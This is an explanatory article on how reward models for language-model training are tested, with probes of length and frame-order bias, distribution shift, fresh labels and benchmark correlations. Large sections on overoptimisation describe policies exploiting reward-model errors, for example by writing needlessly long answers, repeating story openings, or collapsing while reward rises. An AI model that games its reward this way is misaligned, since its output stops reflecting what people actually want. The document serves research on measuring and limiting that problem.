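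VideoReward itself may use the same shortcut. One of the tests included two video generators from its training data and two that weren't in it. VideoReward overrated both generators from the training data and underrated both new ones. For example, people preferred videos from Sora, one of the new generators, in 62% of comparisons, but VideoReward's scores implied 48%. With only four generators, a pattern like this would arise by chance one time in eight.

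### Changing one property at a time

A controlled probe tests whether a reward model responds to a particular property. The tester takes an output, changes only that property, and asks people which version is better. The reward model scores both versions, and the tester checks whether it gives the higher score to the version people preferred. For example, if the two versions differ only in length, any difference in score must come from length.

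People need to judge the changed pairs because the tester may be wrong about which version people prefer, or the change may be too small to notice. The change must also affect only the property being tested, and the result must look like something a real system could produce. Otherwise the reward model might fail for an unrelated reason.

The summarisation study provides an early example. Labellers made small edits to improve summaries, and other labellers compared the edited and original versions without knowing which was which. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, and people 84.1%. But when the edit made the summary shorter, the model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, and people 76.4%.

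The overall figures look close because most of the edits added text. Judging from a breakdown in the study's appendix, which has slightly different totals, only about a quarter of the edits shortened the summary. On edits that lengthened it, the model and people were almost level, at 89.2% and 88.6%. If half the edits had shortened the summary, the overall gap would have been about 5 points instead of 2.

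The model and people can reject the same percentage of edits without agreeing on which ones to reject. Labellers rejected about 11% of the lengthening edits, and so did the model. They agreed on 80.2% of these pairs, almost the same as the 80.3% expected if they had rejected edits independently of each other. The model had learned that longer, edited summaries are usually better, but it showed no sign of recognising the ones that people thought were worse. Testers should therefore report how often the model and people agree on individual pairs, as well as how often each prefers the edited version.

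Other probes in the study show that the model responded to more than length. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model preferred the original 97.2% of the time. It also reacted to single words, though not always correctly. In a summary about a friend smashing the author's phone, a labeller corrected "lost a good friend" to "lost a good phone", and the score fell by 0.64.

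A larger model reduced some faults and worsened others. When the researchers compared a human-written summary with the same summary followed by a needless "What should I do?", the model with 1.3 billion parameters scored the clean version higher only 34.3% of the time, and the larger model did so 74.5% of the time. When they compared a post's title with the same title written twice, the smaller model scored the single title higher 84.6% of the time and the larger one only 58.4%. The researchers did not collect human judgements for these comparisons, but people would presumably prefer the single title.

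### Honest ignorance and polished errors

The assistant study tested its reward model on comparisons that researchers had written to represent helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The model got 86% of them right, more than the 75% that another research group had reported for people. But in all of its most confident mistakes, it scored a thorough, well-written but misleading reply above one that admitted to not knowing the answer.

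The worst case was the question about American presidential elections, where the model preferred a reply that claimed there are 270 electors in all. A candidate needs 270 electors to win. The model's choice could reflect either the crowd workers' preference for polished answers or its having had little or no training on human-written replies.

To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could have a chatbot write a detailed and correct reply, change only the number of electors to make it false, and ask crowd workers to compare each version with an honest "I don't know". A reward model that favoured the false version would be reproducing the workers' judgement if they preferred it too, and making an error of its own if they rejected it.

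The assistant study also includes a more extreme case, in which the training data lacked a whole kind of example. Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons scored far below the 50% expected from guessing when tested on harm comparisons, and those trained only on harm comparisons did the same on helpfulness comparisons. Accuracy that far below chance means the models had learned a rule that usually prefers the wrong response in the new cases, probably because a full answer usually wins in one dataset and a refusal in the other.

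Some new kinds of cases don't cause this reversal. Large reward models lost no accuracy on either task when the summarisation data was added to the assistant data. The assistant models also gave clearly lower scores to harmful replies from another group's chatbot, although its conversations were probably very different from those in their training data. Transfer seems to depend more on whether the features that marked a good answer in training still mark one in the new cases than on how unfamiliar the text looks.

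### Videos with their frames out of order

*IsoVRBench* is the fullest recent set of controlled probes, with 1,000 pairs of videos for each of eight kinds of damage. Each pair contains an AI-generated video and a version that the researchers damaged in one of these ways. Because they know which version is damaged, they don't need a human label for every pair. People checked 45 pairs of each kind to confirm that viewers notice the damage.

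In the Temporal Shuffle test, the researchers cut a video into six segments and rearranged them, so every frame remains but events happen in the wrong order. In Frame Hold, they kept 8 to 12 frames and repeated each until the next, which makes the motion stutter. The table shows the accuracy of nine video reward models on these and four other tests. The medians are calculated from the published results.

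| Change in the test by Li and colleagues | Median reward model | Best reward model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuttering motion (Frame Hold) | 39.8% | 71.6% | 93% |
| Segments out of order (Temporal Shuffle) | 47.7% | 60.8% | 100% |
| Motion regenerated between real frames | 56.8% | 84.7% | 100% |
| One detail of the request changed | 66.2% | 78.9% | 98% |
| Fewer steps of image refinement | 76.8% | 80.5% | 84% |
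| Same request given to a weaker generator | 82.4% | 89.6% | 98% |

The two lowest medians are below 50% because the researchers counted ties as errors, and some models often give both videos the same score. LiFT did so for 61% of pairs. Without ties, the medians are about 54% for stuttering and 53% for shuffled segments, so the typical model is close to guessing and doesn't prefer the damaged videos. People rated only 45 pairs of each kind, which makes their scores imprecise, but that imprecision can't plausibly explain the gap of about 40 points between people and models.

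Existing tests had not revealed this. PickScore scores frames one at a time, so it cannot take their order into account, yet it matched 74% of people's choices in GenAI-Bench, one of the three public tests. Across the nine reward models, no public test had a rank correlation with Temporal Shuffle above 0.37, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

Reward models usually receive only a sample of a video's frames, but this explains only part of the failure. VideoReward's default is 10 frames from each five-second clip. With more frames, its accuracy reached 82.3% on stuttering and 66.1% on shuffled segments. Averaged over all the models tested, including two general-purpose ones, going from four frames to the maximum raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points on stuttering and only 1.5 on shuffling.

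The size of a probe's effect depends on how strong the change is. In a milder version of the refinement test, accuracy on decided pairs fell by 7 to 14 points for eight of the nine reward models. An accuracy figure from a probe therefore means little without a comparison with people on the same pairs.

Shuffled videos matter even though generators rarely put events in a random order. A reward model that ignores frame order could still judge most real videos well, but it may miss stuttering and implausible motion, which are common faults in generated video. A policy trained on a reward model that misses these faults would not learn to avoid them.

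Li and colleagues then trained reward models on 160,000 pairs made in the same way. These reached 85% and 90% on shuffled segments, but the training data contained the same eight kinds of damage as the test, so the scores measure accuracy on new requests, not new kinds of fault. Tests of human choices are better evidence. A model trained only on damaged videos scored 60.1% on one such test, against 56.3% for VideoReward, which has the same design but was trained on human labels. On the other three tests, it scored 2 to 5 points lower than VideoReward. Artificial pairs can teach a reward model to notice a chosen property, but they don't replace human judgements of other properties.

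### Separating style from correctness

*RM-Bench* (2024) applies a similar idea to text. Each prompt has a correct answer and an incorrect one, both written in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with formatting such as headings and lists. *AdaJudge* (2026) explains how the scoring works. Comparing each correct version with each incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three groups:

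- **Easy** comparisons give the correct answer the more elaborate style.
- **Normal** comparisons use the same style for both.
- **Hard** comparisons give the incorrect answer the more elaborate style.

A reward model that responds only to content should do equally well on all three. One that relies on length or formatting should do well on Easy and badly on Hard, as *Patterning in Practice* (2026) notes. In 2024, *RM-Bench* tested nearly 40 reward models and found that even the best struggled to do better than random guessing when style pointed to the wrong answer.

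*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that existing methods for reducing bias raised accuracy on Hard pairs but consistently lowered it on Easy ones. A successful fix would also lower accuracy on Easy pairs, so the drop alone doesn't show that these methods damaged the reward models.

To see why, suppose a reward model scores the correct answer 0.5 points higher than the incorrect one on average, with normally distributed noise whose standard deviation is 1. Suppose it also adds 1 point for a more elaborate style. The correct answer's average lead is then 1.5 on Easy pairs, 0.5 on Normal pairs and −0.5 on Hard pairs. The table shows the effect of removing only the style bonus.

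| Comparison | With a style bonus | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93% | 69% |
| Normal | 69% | 69% |
| Hard | 31% | 69% |

Accuracy on Easy pairs drops by 24 points, although the model's ability to tell right from wrong hasn't changed. A drop on Normal pairs would matter more, because it would mean the fix had damaged the model's judgement of content.

The overall *RM-Bench* score can also be misleading. *Patterning in Practice* explains that the score weights chat, maths, code and safety equally, but *RightDiff* (2026) counts 529 prompts for maths and only 129 for chat. Each chat prompt therefore affects the total about four times as much as each maths prompt, and the chat score is the least precise of the four.

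### Accuracy by subject

Controlled probes show which properties a reward model misses, but not how often it fails on ordinary requests. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models with human votes in four areas. Its researchers work at two Californian universities and at Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena. One of the models was Arena's own, which has 32 billion parameters and whose training data included more than five million human comparisons. The other was the public model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B.

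| Subject in the test by Li, Huang and colleagues | Pairs | Arena's model | Public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Maths | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Other specialist knowledge | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

The margins of error are about 4 to 8 percentage points. Arena's model was clearly more accurate on maths than on any other subject, and the public model did barely better than guessing on coding. An average over all four subjects would not show either result.

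Maths may be easiest for reward models partly because a maths answer is usually right or wrong, so voters probably disagree less often and the accuracy ceiling is higher. Collecting several votes on each pair would show how much of the difference in accuracy comes from the voters and how much from the reward models.

The gap between the two models is easier to interpret, because both judged the same pairs. Arena's model led by 15 to 17 points in three subjects, but by only 6 in specialist knowledge. It has four times as many parameters as the public model. It probably also had the advantage of training on more similar users and requests, since the prompts came from Arena's own site and its training votes may well have too.

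High scores on standard tests don't guarantee accuracy on such requests. *One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of biases in current reward models, lists the same public model among those near the state of the art on RewardBench 2. The model still matched fewer than 60% of people's votes on everyday requests. The two tests measure different things, since website visitors may vote for an answer that an expert would mark wrong, but a developer who wants to predict those votes can't rely on RewardBench 2.

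These errors can change conclusions about whole systems. Li, Huang and colleagues ranked 18 chatbots on everyday requests with each reward model, and the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of only 0.25.

### When the policy itself changes

Normal use of a reward model also creates new kinds of cases, because training a policy with it changes how the policy writes. The reward model then has to score outputs unlike those in its training data. In the assistant study, the final reward model was 74% accurate on comparisons between replies from the earliest chatbot, 70% on replies chosen with the help of an earlier reward model, and 67% on replies from chatbots trained by reinforcement learning.

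A simple predictor can become no better than chance. In the summarisation study, one predictor picked the summary to which a language model assigned the higher probability. It matched labellers about 62% of the time on summaries from the smaller policy before reinforcement learning, but only 47% on summaries from the larger policy after it.

A reward model's accuracy falls partly because the comparisons get harder. The assistant study's researchers suggest that good replies take more skill to tell apart, that two good replies tend to have similar scores, and that the model had fewer good replies to learn from. Only the last of these reasons involves missing training data.

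When accuracy falls on a new policy's outputs, calibration can help show whether the pairs are closer in quality or the reward model's judgement is outdated. Suppose the typical difference between two scores was 1.2 for the old policy, which implies an accuracy of 77%, and is 0.6 for the new one, which implies 65%. If accuracy does fall to 65%, the reward model is still well calibrated and the pairs are closer. If accuracy falls to 65% but the typical difference stays at 1.2, the model has become overconfident on the new outputs. The assistant study found signs of overconfidence at high scores. Its chatbots kept improving, but workers' preferences didn't match the reward model's predictions. The researchers attributed a significant part of the mismatch to the change in the policy's outputs.

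### Collecting fresh labels

The usual remedy is to have people compare the new policy's outputs, then retrain the reward model on the old and new labels together. In the assistant study, researchers did this about once a week for five weeks. The summarisation study also ran in rounds, and the training data for its final reward models included about 8,700 comparisons in which both summaries came from policies trained by reinforcement learning on an earlier reward model.

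The assistant study tested whether new labels help because they are new or just because they add to the total. The researchers trained one reward model on 44,000 comparisons from the earliest stage and another on 44,000 drawn equally from three stages, then used each to train a chatbot. Crowd workers clearly preferred the chatbot trained with the mixed data, so the newer comparisons helped more than an equal number of old ones.

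However, fresh labels are always slightly out of date, because the retrained reward model is used to train another policy, whose outputs change again. Reinforcement learning also tends to make a policy's outputs more alike, which leaves less variety for people to compare. The assistant study partly dealt with this by collecting replies from several versions of the chatbot at once.

Each new label is also less informative when the outputs are close in quality. If people split 80–20 on a typical early pair and 60–40 on a late one, it takes about 13 times as many labels on the late pair to identify the more popular output with the same confidence. This follows from the same tally as for careful and careless workers, since the squared average divided by the variance is 0.56 for an early label and 0.042 for a late one.

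Collecting more labels doesn't help if the collection method leaves out the cases that matter. When the assistant study's crowd workers tried to provoke harmful behaviour, they chose the more harmful reply at each turn, and the conversation continued from that reply. The data therefore contained many examples of what a chatbot shouldn't do, but hardly any of a skilful response late in such a conversation, such as explaining why a request is harmful and talking the person out of it. The reward model had little basis for preferring such a response to a flat refusal. More rounds under the same instructions would have left the same gap, so the researchers concluded that workers should choose the best reply instead.

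## Whether higher accuracy gives better results when the score is optimised

Fresh labels can keep a reward model accurate as the policy changes, but developers want accuracy only because they expect it to produce better outputs. Pairwise accuracy is an average over all the pairs in a test set, whereas optimisation favours the outputs with the highest scores. An output can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The harder developers optimise the score, the more the result depends on a few top-scoring outputs, which barely affect the average.

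### Small random errors

The simplest way to optimise a score is best-of-n, which draws n outputs for a prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Suppose the true quality of the outputs and their scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.59, which corresponds to an accuracy of 70% by the arcsine formula. The highest of 16 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so a perfect reward model would raise quality by that much. With the imperfect one, an output whose score is $s$ standard deviations above average has an expected quality only $0.59s$ standard deviations above average, so the gain is 0.59 × 1.77, or about 1.04 standard deviations.

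The scores greatly overstate this gain. If each score is the true quality plus independent normal noise, a correlation of 0.59 means that the noise has nearly twice the variance of true quality. The winner's score will then be about 3.0 standard deviations of true quality above average, but only 1.04 of that is real. Gao and colleagues derive the general rule that the real share of the excess equals the variance of true quality divided by the variance of the scores, which is about 35% here. They treat this as one form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

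Quality never falls in this case. Drawing 1,000 outputs instead of 16 raises the gain in quality from 1.04 to 1.91, even though the gap between score and quality widens.

### Rare large errors

A reward model could instead score 999 outputs in a thousand at exactly their true quality, but give the remaining one a score of 10 because of some feature it contains, although its true quality is 2 standard deviations below average. This model would be about 99.8% accurate on random pairs, because few pairs include an overrated output. The table shows the average true quality of the output selected using this model and using the 70% accurate model, in standard deviations above the mean.

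| Outputs drawn | 70% accurate, normal errors | 99.8% accurate, rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| 100 | 1.47 | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 1.91 | −0.07 |
| 10,000 | 2.26 | −2.00 |

Up to 100 draws, the more accurate model is clearly better. With 1,000 draws, the chance that at least one output is overrated reaches 63%, and the gain disappears. A test on 1,000 random pairs would contain only about two such outputs, so a tester could easily miss the fault.

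Even if the overrated outputs were of average quality, the gain would fall from 2.27 at 100 draws to about 1.2 at 1,000. A higher score always indicates higher quality as well as a larger error when the errors are normally distributed, but with heavier-tailed errors the highest scores are due almost entirely to error.

Systematic errors can have the same effect. If a reward model uses length as a shortcut for quality, a policy trained on its score can write answers longer than any in the training data, so long that the extra length adds nothing or makes them worse. Gao and colleagues saw policies trained this way write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

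Frick and colleagues drew up to 32 answers to each question from the same chatbot and had reward models pick the best. On a set of coding problems, where a program could check the answers, many reward models picked worse answers as the number of draws grew. Pairwise accuracy gave some warning in this case. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward ranked a correct program above an incorrect one only 49% of the time, and InternLM2-7B-Reward 44%. A crude baseline based on length scored 31%, which suggests that the longer answer was usually the wrong one.

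### Experiments with a gold reward model

Tracing the rise and fall of quality in detail would take a huge number of human labels, because outputs must be judged at every stage of optimisation. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided this by replacing people with a gold reward model, a fixed model whose score counts as the truth. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They held out 10% and trained smaller reward models, known as proxies, on the rest. Then they optimised a policy's answers against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

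They measured the amount of optimisation by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which reflects how far the new policy has moved from the original. It is the average logarithm of how many times likelier an output is under the new policy, taken over the new policy's outputs. For best-of-n it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.8 for 16 draws and 5.9 for 1,000. Writing $d$ for the square root of the divergence, they found that the gain in gold score followed a simple curve:

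$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ is the initial rate of gain, and $\beta$ determines how quickly the gain turns into a loss. The slope of the curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, where it equals $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$.

With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gain peaks at 1.0 when $d = 2$, which takes about 150 draws. After 60,000 draws, $d$ is about 3.2 and the gain has fallen to 0.66. Halving $\beta$ would double the maximum gain, but reaching it would take about 24 million draws.

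Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 draws and then tested it with 60,000, so its success there was a real prediction. For reinforcement learning, a slightly different curve fitted better:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

With reinforcement learning, the true score also rises and then falls. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n did for the same gain, so a given divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation for both methods.

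Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so they could be optimised further before the gold score fell. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxies' training data. A penalty on divergence didn't help in their experiments because it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

Their formula for reinforcement learning also gives an estimate of how much fresh labels help. If developers divide the distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and retrain the reward model at each one, the final gold score rises by $\beta d \log k$, assuming that the coefficients stay the same and distances add up across stages. Retraining doesn't recover the gain lost to random errors, which lower $\alpha$.

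Gao and colleagues expected two proxies with the same held-out loss to withstand optimisation equally well, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data. They plotted held-out loss against the gold score after 1,000 draws and found what they call weak evidence for this.

These proxies shared an architecture, a set of prompts and a source of labels, so they probably made similar kinds of errors. Reward models from different laboratories could have the same held-out loss but make very different errors in the outputs they score highest, so developers may not be able to choose between them by loss alone. Comparison with the gold score also can't show whether labellers' choices match what people really want, because the gold score is correct by definition.

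### A limit set by data and divergence

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how overoptimisation depends on the amount of data. The data curve that Aouad and colleagues fitted in September 2026 is part of a broader law, in which the largest possible gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the divergence budget, the furthest the policy may move from its starting point.

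For their proof, they assume a large set of possible answers. Each answer has a quality drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of the answers relevant. Whoever chooses the pairs to compare knows neither the answers' quality nor which prompts will come up later. The starting policy picks among relevant answers without regard to quality.

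Divergence and data each limit the gain. A policy that stays within the budget $K$ can't gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, even if it knows the quality of every answer. Meanwhile, $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. Since the comparisons contain no information about any other answer, the policy can do no better than choose the best of these. Together, the limits give

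$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

If there are 100,000 comparisons and 1% of answers are relevant to each prompt, the logarithm is 7.6 and the gain can't exceed $3.9\sigma$. Ten times as much data would raise this limit by only 14%. The formula also suggests a divergence budget of about 7.6 for the smaller dataset, since a lower budget would rule out some of the possible gain. A higher budget wouldn't raise the limit, and the policy could exploit the reward model's errors more.

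The same upper limit holds when labels are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry model. Aouad and colleagues also prove that, with a suitable choice of comparisons, a policy can get within a constant factor of this limit.

The least realistic assumption is that the answers' qualities are independent. Under this assumption, judging one answer reveals nothing about a similar one, whereas a reward model is useful because it can score answers that nobody has compared. The fraction $p$ represents this ability only loosely. The formula also limits what the best possible policy could gain rather than estimating what a policy trained on a faulty score will gain, so it doesn't predict a fall in quality.

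The researchers tested how the gain depends on data. For each proxy, they sampled up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score reached at any number of samples. They also tried a method that approximates reinforcement learning by giving high-scoring answers more weight.

Across ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and optimisation method, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 94.7% to 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain. The 97% to 99% range in the paper's abstract covers only noise-free labels. A plain logarithm fitted slightly, but not significantly, better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels.

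The researchers used the gold score to find each peak, so their results show what developers could gain by stopping optimisation exactly at the peak. Developers without a gold score would need new human labels to find it.

### Evidence that accuracy predicts results

Frick and colleagues had people judge the final outputs. They used each of nine reward models to train the same chatbot, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The chatbot wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and the reward model scored them. The highest-scoring answer became the winner, and another picked at random became the loser. The researchers then trained the chatbot on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes winners more likely and losers less likely without a separate reinforcement-learning step. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the resulting chatbots and a few unmodified ones.

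The researchers compared the resulting ratings with each reward model's performance on their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations. Accuracy on individual human votes was the best predictor of the ratings, with a correlation of 0.77. Accuracy in ranking whole chatbots had almost no correlation with them, which would make sense if some reward models rank chatbots by recognising each one's style.

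With only nine reward models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The true value may also be lower because the researchers picked the best of many measures. The conditions were also favourable, because the test votes and the final votes came from the same website and the reward models scored only answers from the original chatbot. The policy therefore couldn't find new errors to exploit as it changed. Even so, four of the nine reward models produced a chatbot with a slightly lower rating than the original.

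Accuracy on the older RewardBench correlated negatively with these ratings. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unpublished requests from real users. On most prompts, a reward model has to score one correct answer above three incorrect ones, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. The test covers factual accuracy, following precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several correct answers.

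Malik and colleagues then tested 113 reward models using best-of-16 sampling. Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small chatbot from the Allen Institute for AI, wrote 16 answers to each question from seven other tests of skills such as maths, coding and factual knowledge. The answer that a reward model scored highest counted as the chatbot's answer. The reward models' average results on the seven tests had a correlation of 0.87 with their scores on RewardBench 2.

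This is much firmer evidence than a correlation based on nine models, although some of the 113 were variants the researchers trained themselves, which may have been alike. The two tasks are also similar, since a model that can pick the best of four answers can probably pick a good one from 16. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also found a positive correlation between benchmark scores and best-of-n results. The correlation was stronger when the reward model had to rank one answer above several others than when it compared a single pair.

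### Scores on RewardBench 2

The best reward model in the RewardBench 2 paper, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.1%. Google's general language model Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5%. The hardest area was following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, and the best model scored 66.3% there. The Skywork model that did poorly on everyday requests in the *DualEval* study scored 78.4% overall.

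*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores, 93.4% for the chat version of GPT-5 and 92.0% for Gemini-3-Pro, but these don't show whether either model is better than the 2025 leader. The paper splits each set of four answers into three pairs, which raises the average score for guessing to 50%, and leaves out the questions with several correct answers. A model that gets 93.4% of these pairs right would pass between 80% and 93% of the full sets.

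### Weaker links in reinforcement learning

Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train the chatbot Tulu 3 8B SFT by reinforcement learning. Its average score on nine tests was 54.1 before this training. The worst reward models gave poor results, but many with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised its average to about the same level, close to the 60.3 of a version trained with DPO, so a better reward model made little difference within that range.

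Some of the highest-scoring reward models did worse than this. The researchers had built them from a different chatbot, Llama 3.1 Instruct, instead of from a model in the policy's own line of development. Reward models trained on different prompts from the policy also did worse, but by less. The mismatched models still worked well for best-of-16. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers who use reinforcement learning to apply the best reward model's training recipe to their own chatbot instead of using the finished reward model.

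The experiment doesn't show why a shared origin matters. A reward model built from the policy's own ancestor may be better at telling the policy's outputs apart, which a benchmark of answers from many other chatbots would not measure.

Malik and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Razin and colleagues, which found that the results of reinforcement learning depend on both the reward model's accuracy and how much its scores vary between one policy's outputs for the same prompt.

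Two equally accurate reward models can give different results in reinforcement learning. For example, a policy might be equally likely to give each of four answers. One reward model scores them 0, 1, 2 and 3, and another scores them 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. Both order every pair correctly and would pick the same answer in best-of-n. In reinforcement learning with a divergence penalty of weight 1, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's probability by $e^r$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. The probability of the best answer rises from 25% to 64% with the first reward model, but only to 25.4% with the second.

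Multiplying all the second model's scores by 100 would solve the problem here. It wouldn't help a reward model whose scores are well spread for some prompts and bunched together for others. Some algorithms standardise the scores for each prompt separately, which should make them less sensitive to differences in spread.

### Right verdicts with the wrong reasons

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) lists several papers, including one by Wen and colleagues from 2024, that found a reward model's accuracy can be a poor predictor of the results of optimisation. Lai and colleagues suggest this happens because a reward model can choose the right answer for a bad reason, which the policy then learns to exploit.

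One study examined generative reward models, which are language models that write an assessment before giving a verdict. Two of these, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, were almost equally accurate on three benchmarks, scoring 74.7% and 74.1% respectively on one of them, HelpSteer3. The researchers used each model to train the same small chatbot by reinforcement learning. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the chatbot's average performance on other tests improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

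To check the reasoning, Lai and colleagues had Gemini-3-Pro write a reference explanation for each correct verdict and decide whether the reward model's explanation matched it. In one example, a person says a presentation went terribly. The reward model correctly picks the kinder reply, but its explanation cites the bullet points instead of the empathy. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had explanations that did not match the reference, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

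The researchers then tested two predictors of the trained chatbots' performance: ordinary accuracy and a stricter score that counts a verdict only if the explanation also matches.

| Benchmark in the test by Lai and colleagues | Correlation of accuracy with results | Correlation of stricter score with results |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations | 0.22 | 0.96 |

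Most of this contrast comes from RRM-32B alone. Among the six other reward models whose results the paper lists, accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlates with performance at 0.81 and the stricter score at 0.90. Adding RRM-32B, with an average performance of about 55, reproduces the published values of 0.37 and 0.95. As with *Personalized RewardBench*, there are too few reward models to tell which measure predicts performance better in general, but RRM-32B clearly failed in a way that ordinary accuracy did not detect.

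Another weakness is that Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged the matches, so the stricter score may partly measure how closely a reward model's reasoning resembles Gemini's. Lai and colleagues did check Gemini's judgements against those of human annotators, and they acknowledge that a correct verdict can have several good explanations.

The training experiments are more persuasive because they changed the reward model's reasoning while leaving its accuracy nearly the same. The researchers trained one 8-billion-parameter reward model to give correct verdicts and another to give matching explanations as well. Their accuracies on HelpSteer3 were 72.9% and 73.1%, but the chatbots trained with them averaged 57.6 and 59.7.

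Training for correct verdicts alone raised the reward model's pairwise accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%. Yet the chatbot trained with this reward model did worse than the chatbot trained with the original, which averaged 58.1. The gap between the chatbots is small, but it suggests training on verdicts can raise a reward model's benchmark accuracy without making it more useful.

### Judges of creative writing

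In October 2026, Raychev and colleagues tested whether a reward model is better for training if it reasons before giving a verdict. They used short stories, whose quality no program can check. They first trained a gold judge with 32 billion parameters on pairs of stories from Reddit, treating the story with more votes as the better one, and it matched 79% of held-out labels. The gold judge then labelled more pairs, and they trained smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on those labels.

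Some of these judges reasoned before answering, while others gave only an answer. The researchers used each judge to train a policy by online DPO. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for a prompt, the judge chose one, and the policy learned from the choice. Unlike in Frick and colleagues' experiment, the judge assessed new outputs throughout training, so the policy could learn to write stories that the judge overrated.

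At every size, the reasoning judges matched the gold judge on the fixed test set more often than the answer-only judges did. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the answer-only judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge. In five of the eight, the difference was larger than random variation in the recorded comparisons could easily explain. The average lead at the peak was 126 points, which on the usual Elo scale means the gold judge would choose the answer-only policy's story about 67% of the time.

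One reasoning judge also became less useful as it became more accurate. Its accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 training steps to 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version trained a better policy. Size still helped among answer-only judges, where the largest, with 14 billion parameters, was the strongest for training a policy of 4 billion parameters.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the researchers trained the reasoning judges by reinforcement learning and the answer-only judges by copying the correct verdicts. The gold judge was an answer-only model from the same family, Qwen3, so the answer-only judges may have shared its quirks.

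A small check with a different judge somewhat supports this worry. In two of the settings, the gold ratings imply that the answer-only policies should win about 75% of comparisons, again assuming the usual Elo scale. The second judge chose their stories in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 63%). The interval includes an even split but not 75%, so at least part of the lead was probably specific to the gold judge.

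Gold ratings were also high despite repetition that readers would notice. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the answer-only policy at its peak began with the same line. A judge that sees two stories at a time can't easily penalise this repetition, because each story may look good on its own.

### What could reconcile the results

The strength of optimisation explains part of the disagreement. Best-of-16 chooses among the original policy's outputs and diverges from that policy by only 1.8, so average accuracy on ordinary outputs matters most. In the invented example, the 99.8% accurate model was still far ahead at 16 draws and failed only at around 1,000. Online training gives a policy many more chances to find rare or systematic errors. This fits the strong correlation for best-of-16 and the weaker ones for reinforcement learning.

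Comparing reward models of similar accuracy also weakens the correlation. If accuracy and results have a correlation of 0.87 across a wide range of models, the correlation drops to about 0.40 in a group whose accuracy varies only a quarter as much, assuming a linear relationship with the same scatter. Frick and colleagues chose reward models that already did well on RewardBench, so one would expect a weak correlation with its scores. A narrow range doesn't make a correlation negative by itself, but chance could with only nine models. Malik and colleagues also suspect that developers had tuned some reward models to the old benchmark.

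Finally, the tests differ in how closely they resemble the outputs the reward model will score in use. Frick and colleagues' human votes came from the same website as their final ratings, whereas a general benchmark contains few outputs from the policy a developer wants to train. To separate these explanations, researchers could use the same wide range of reward models for both best-of-n selection and online training, and have people judge the outputs at several stages. They could then measure each reward model's accuracy on ordinary outputs and, separately, on the highest-scoring outputs of partly trained policies. If only the second measure predicted the results of online training, the problem would be the choice of test cases rather than the use of accuracy as a measure.
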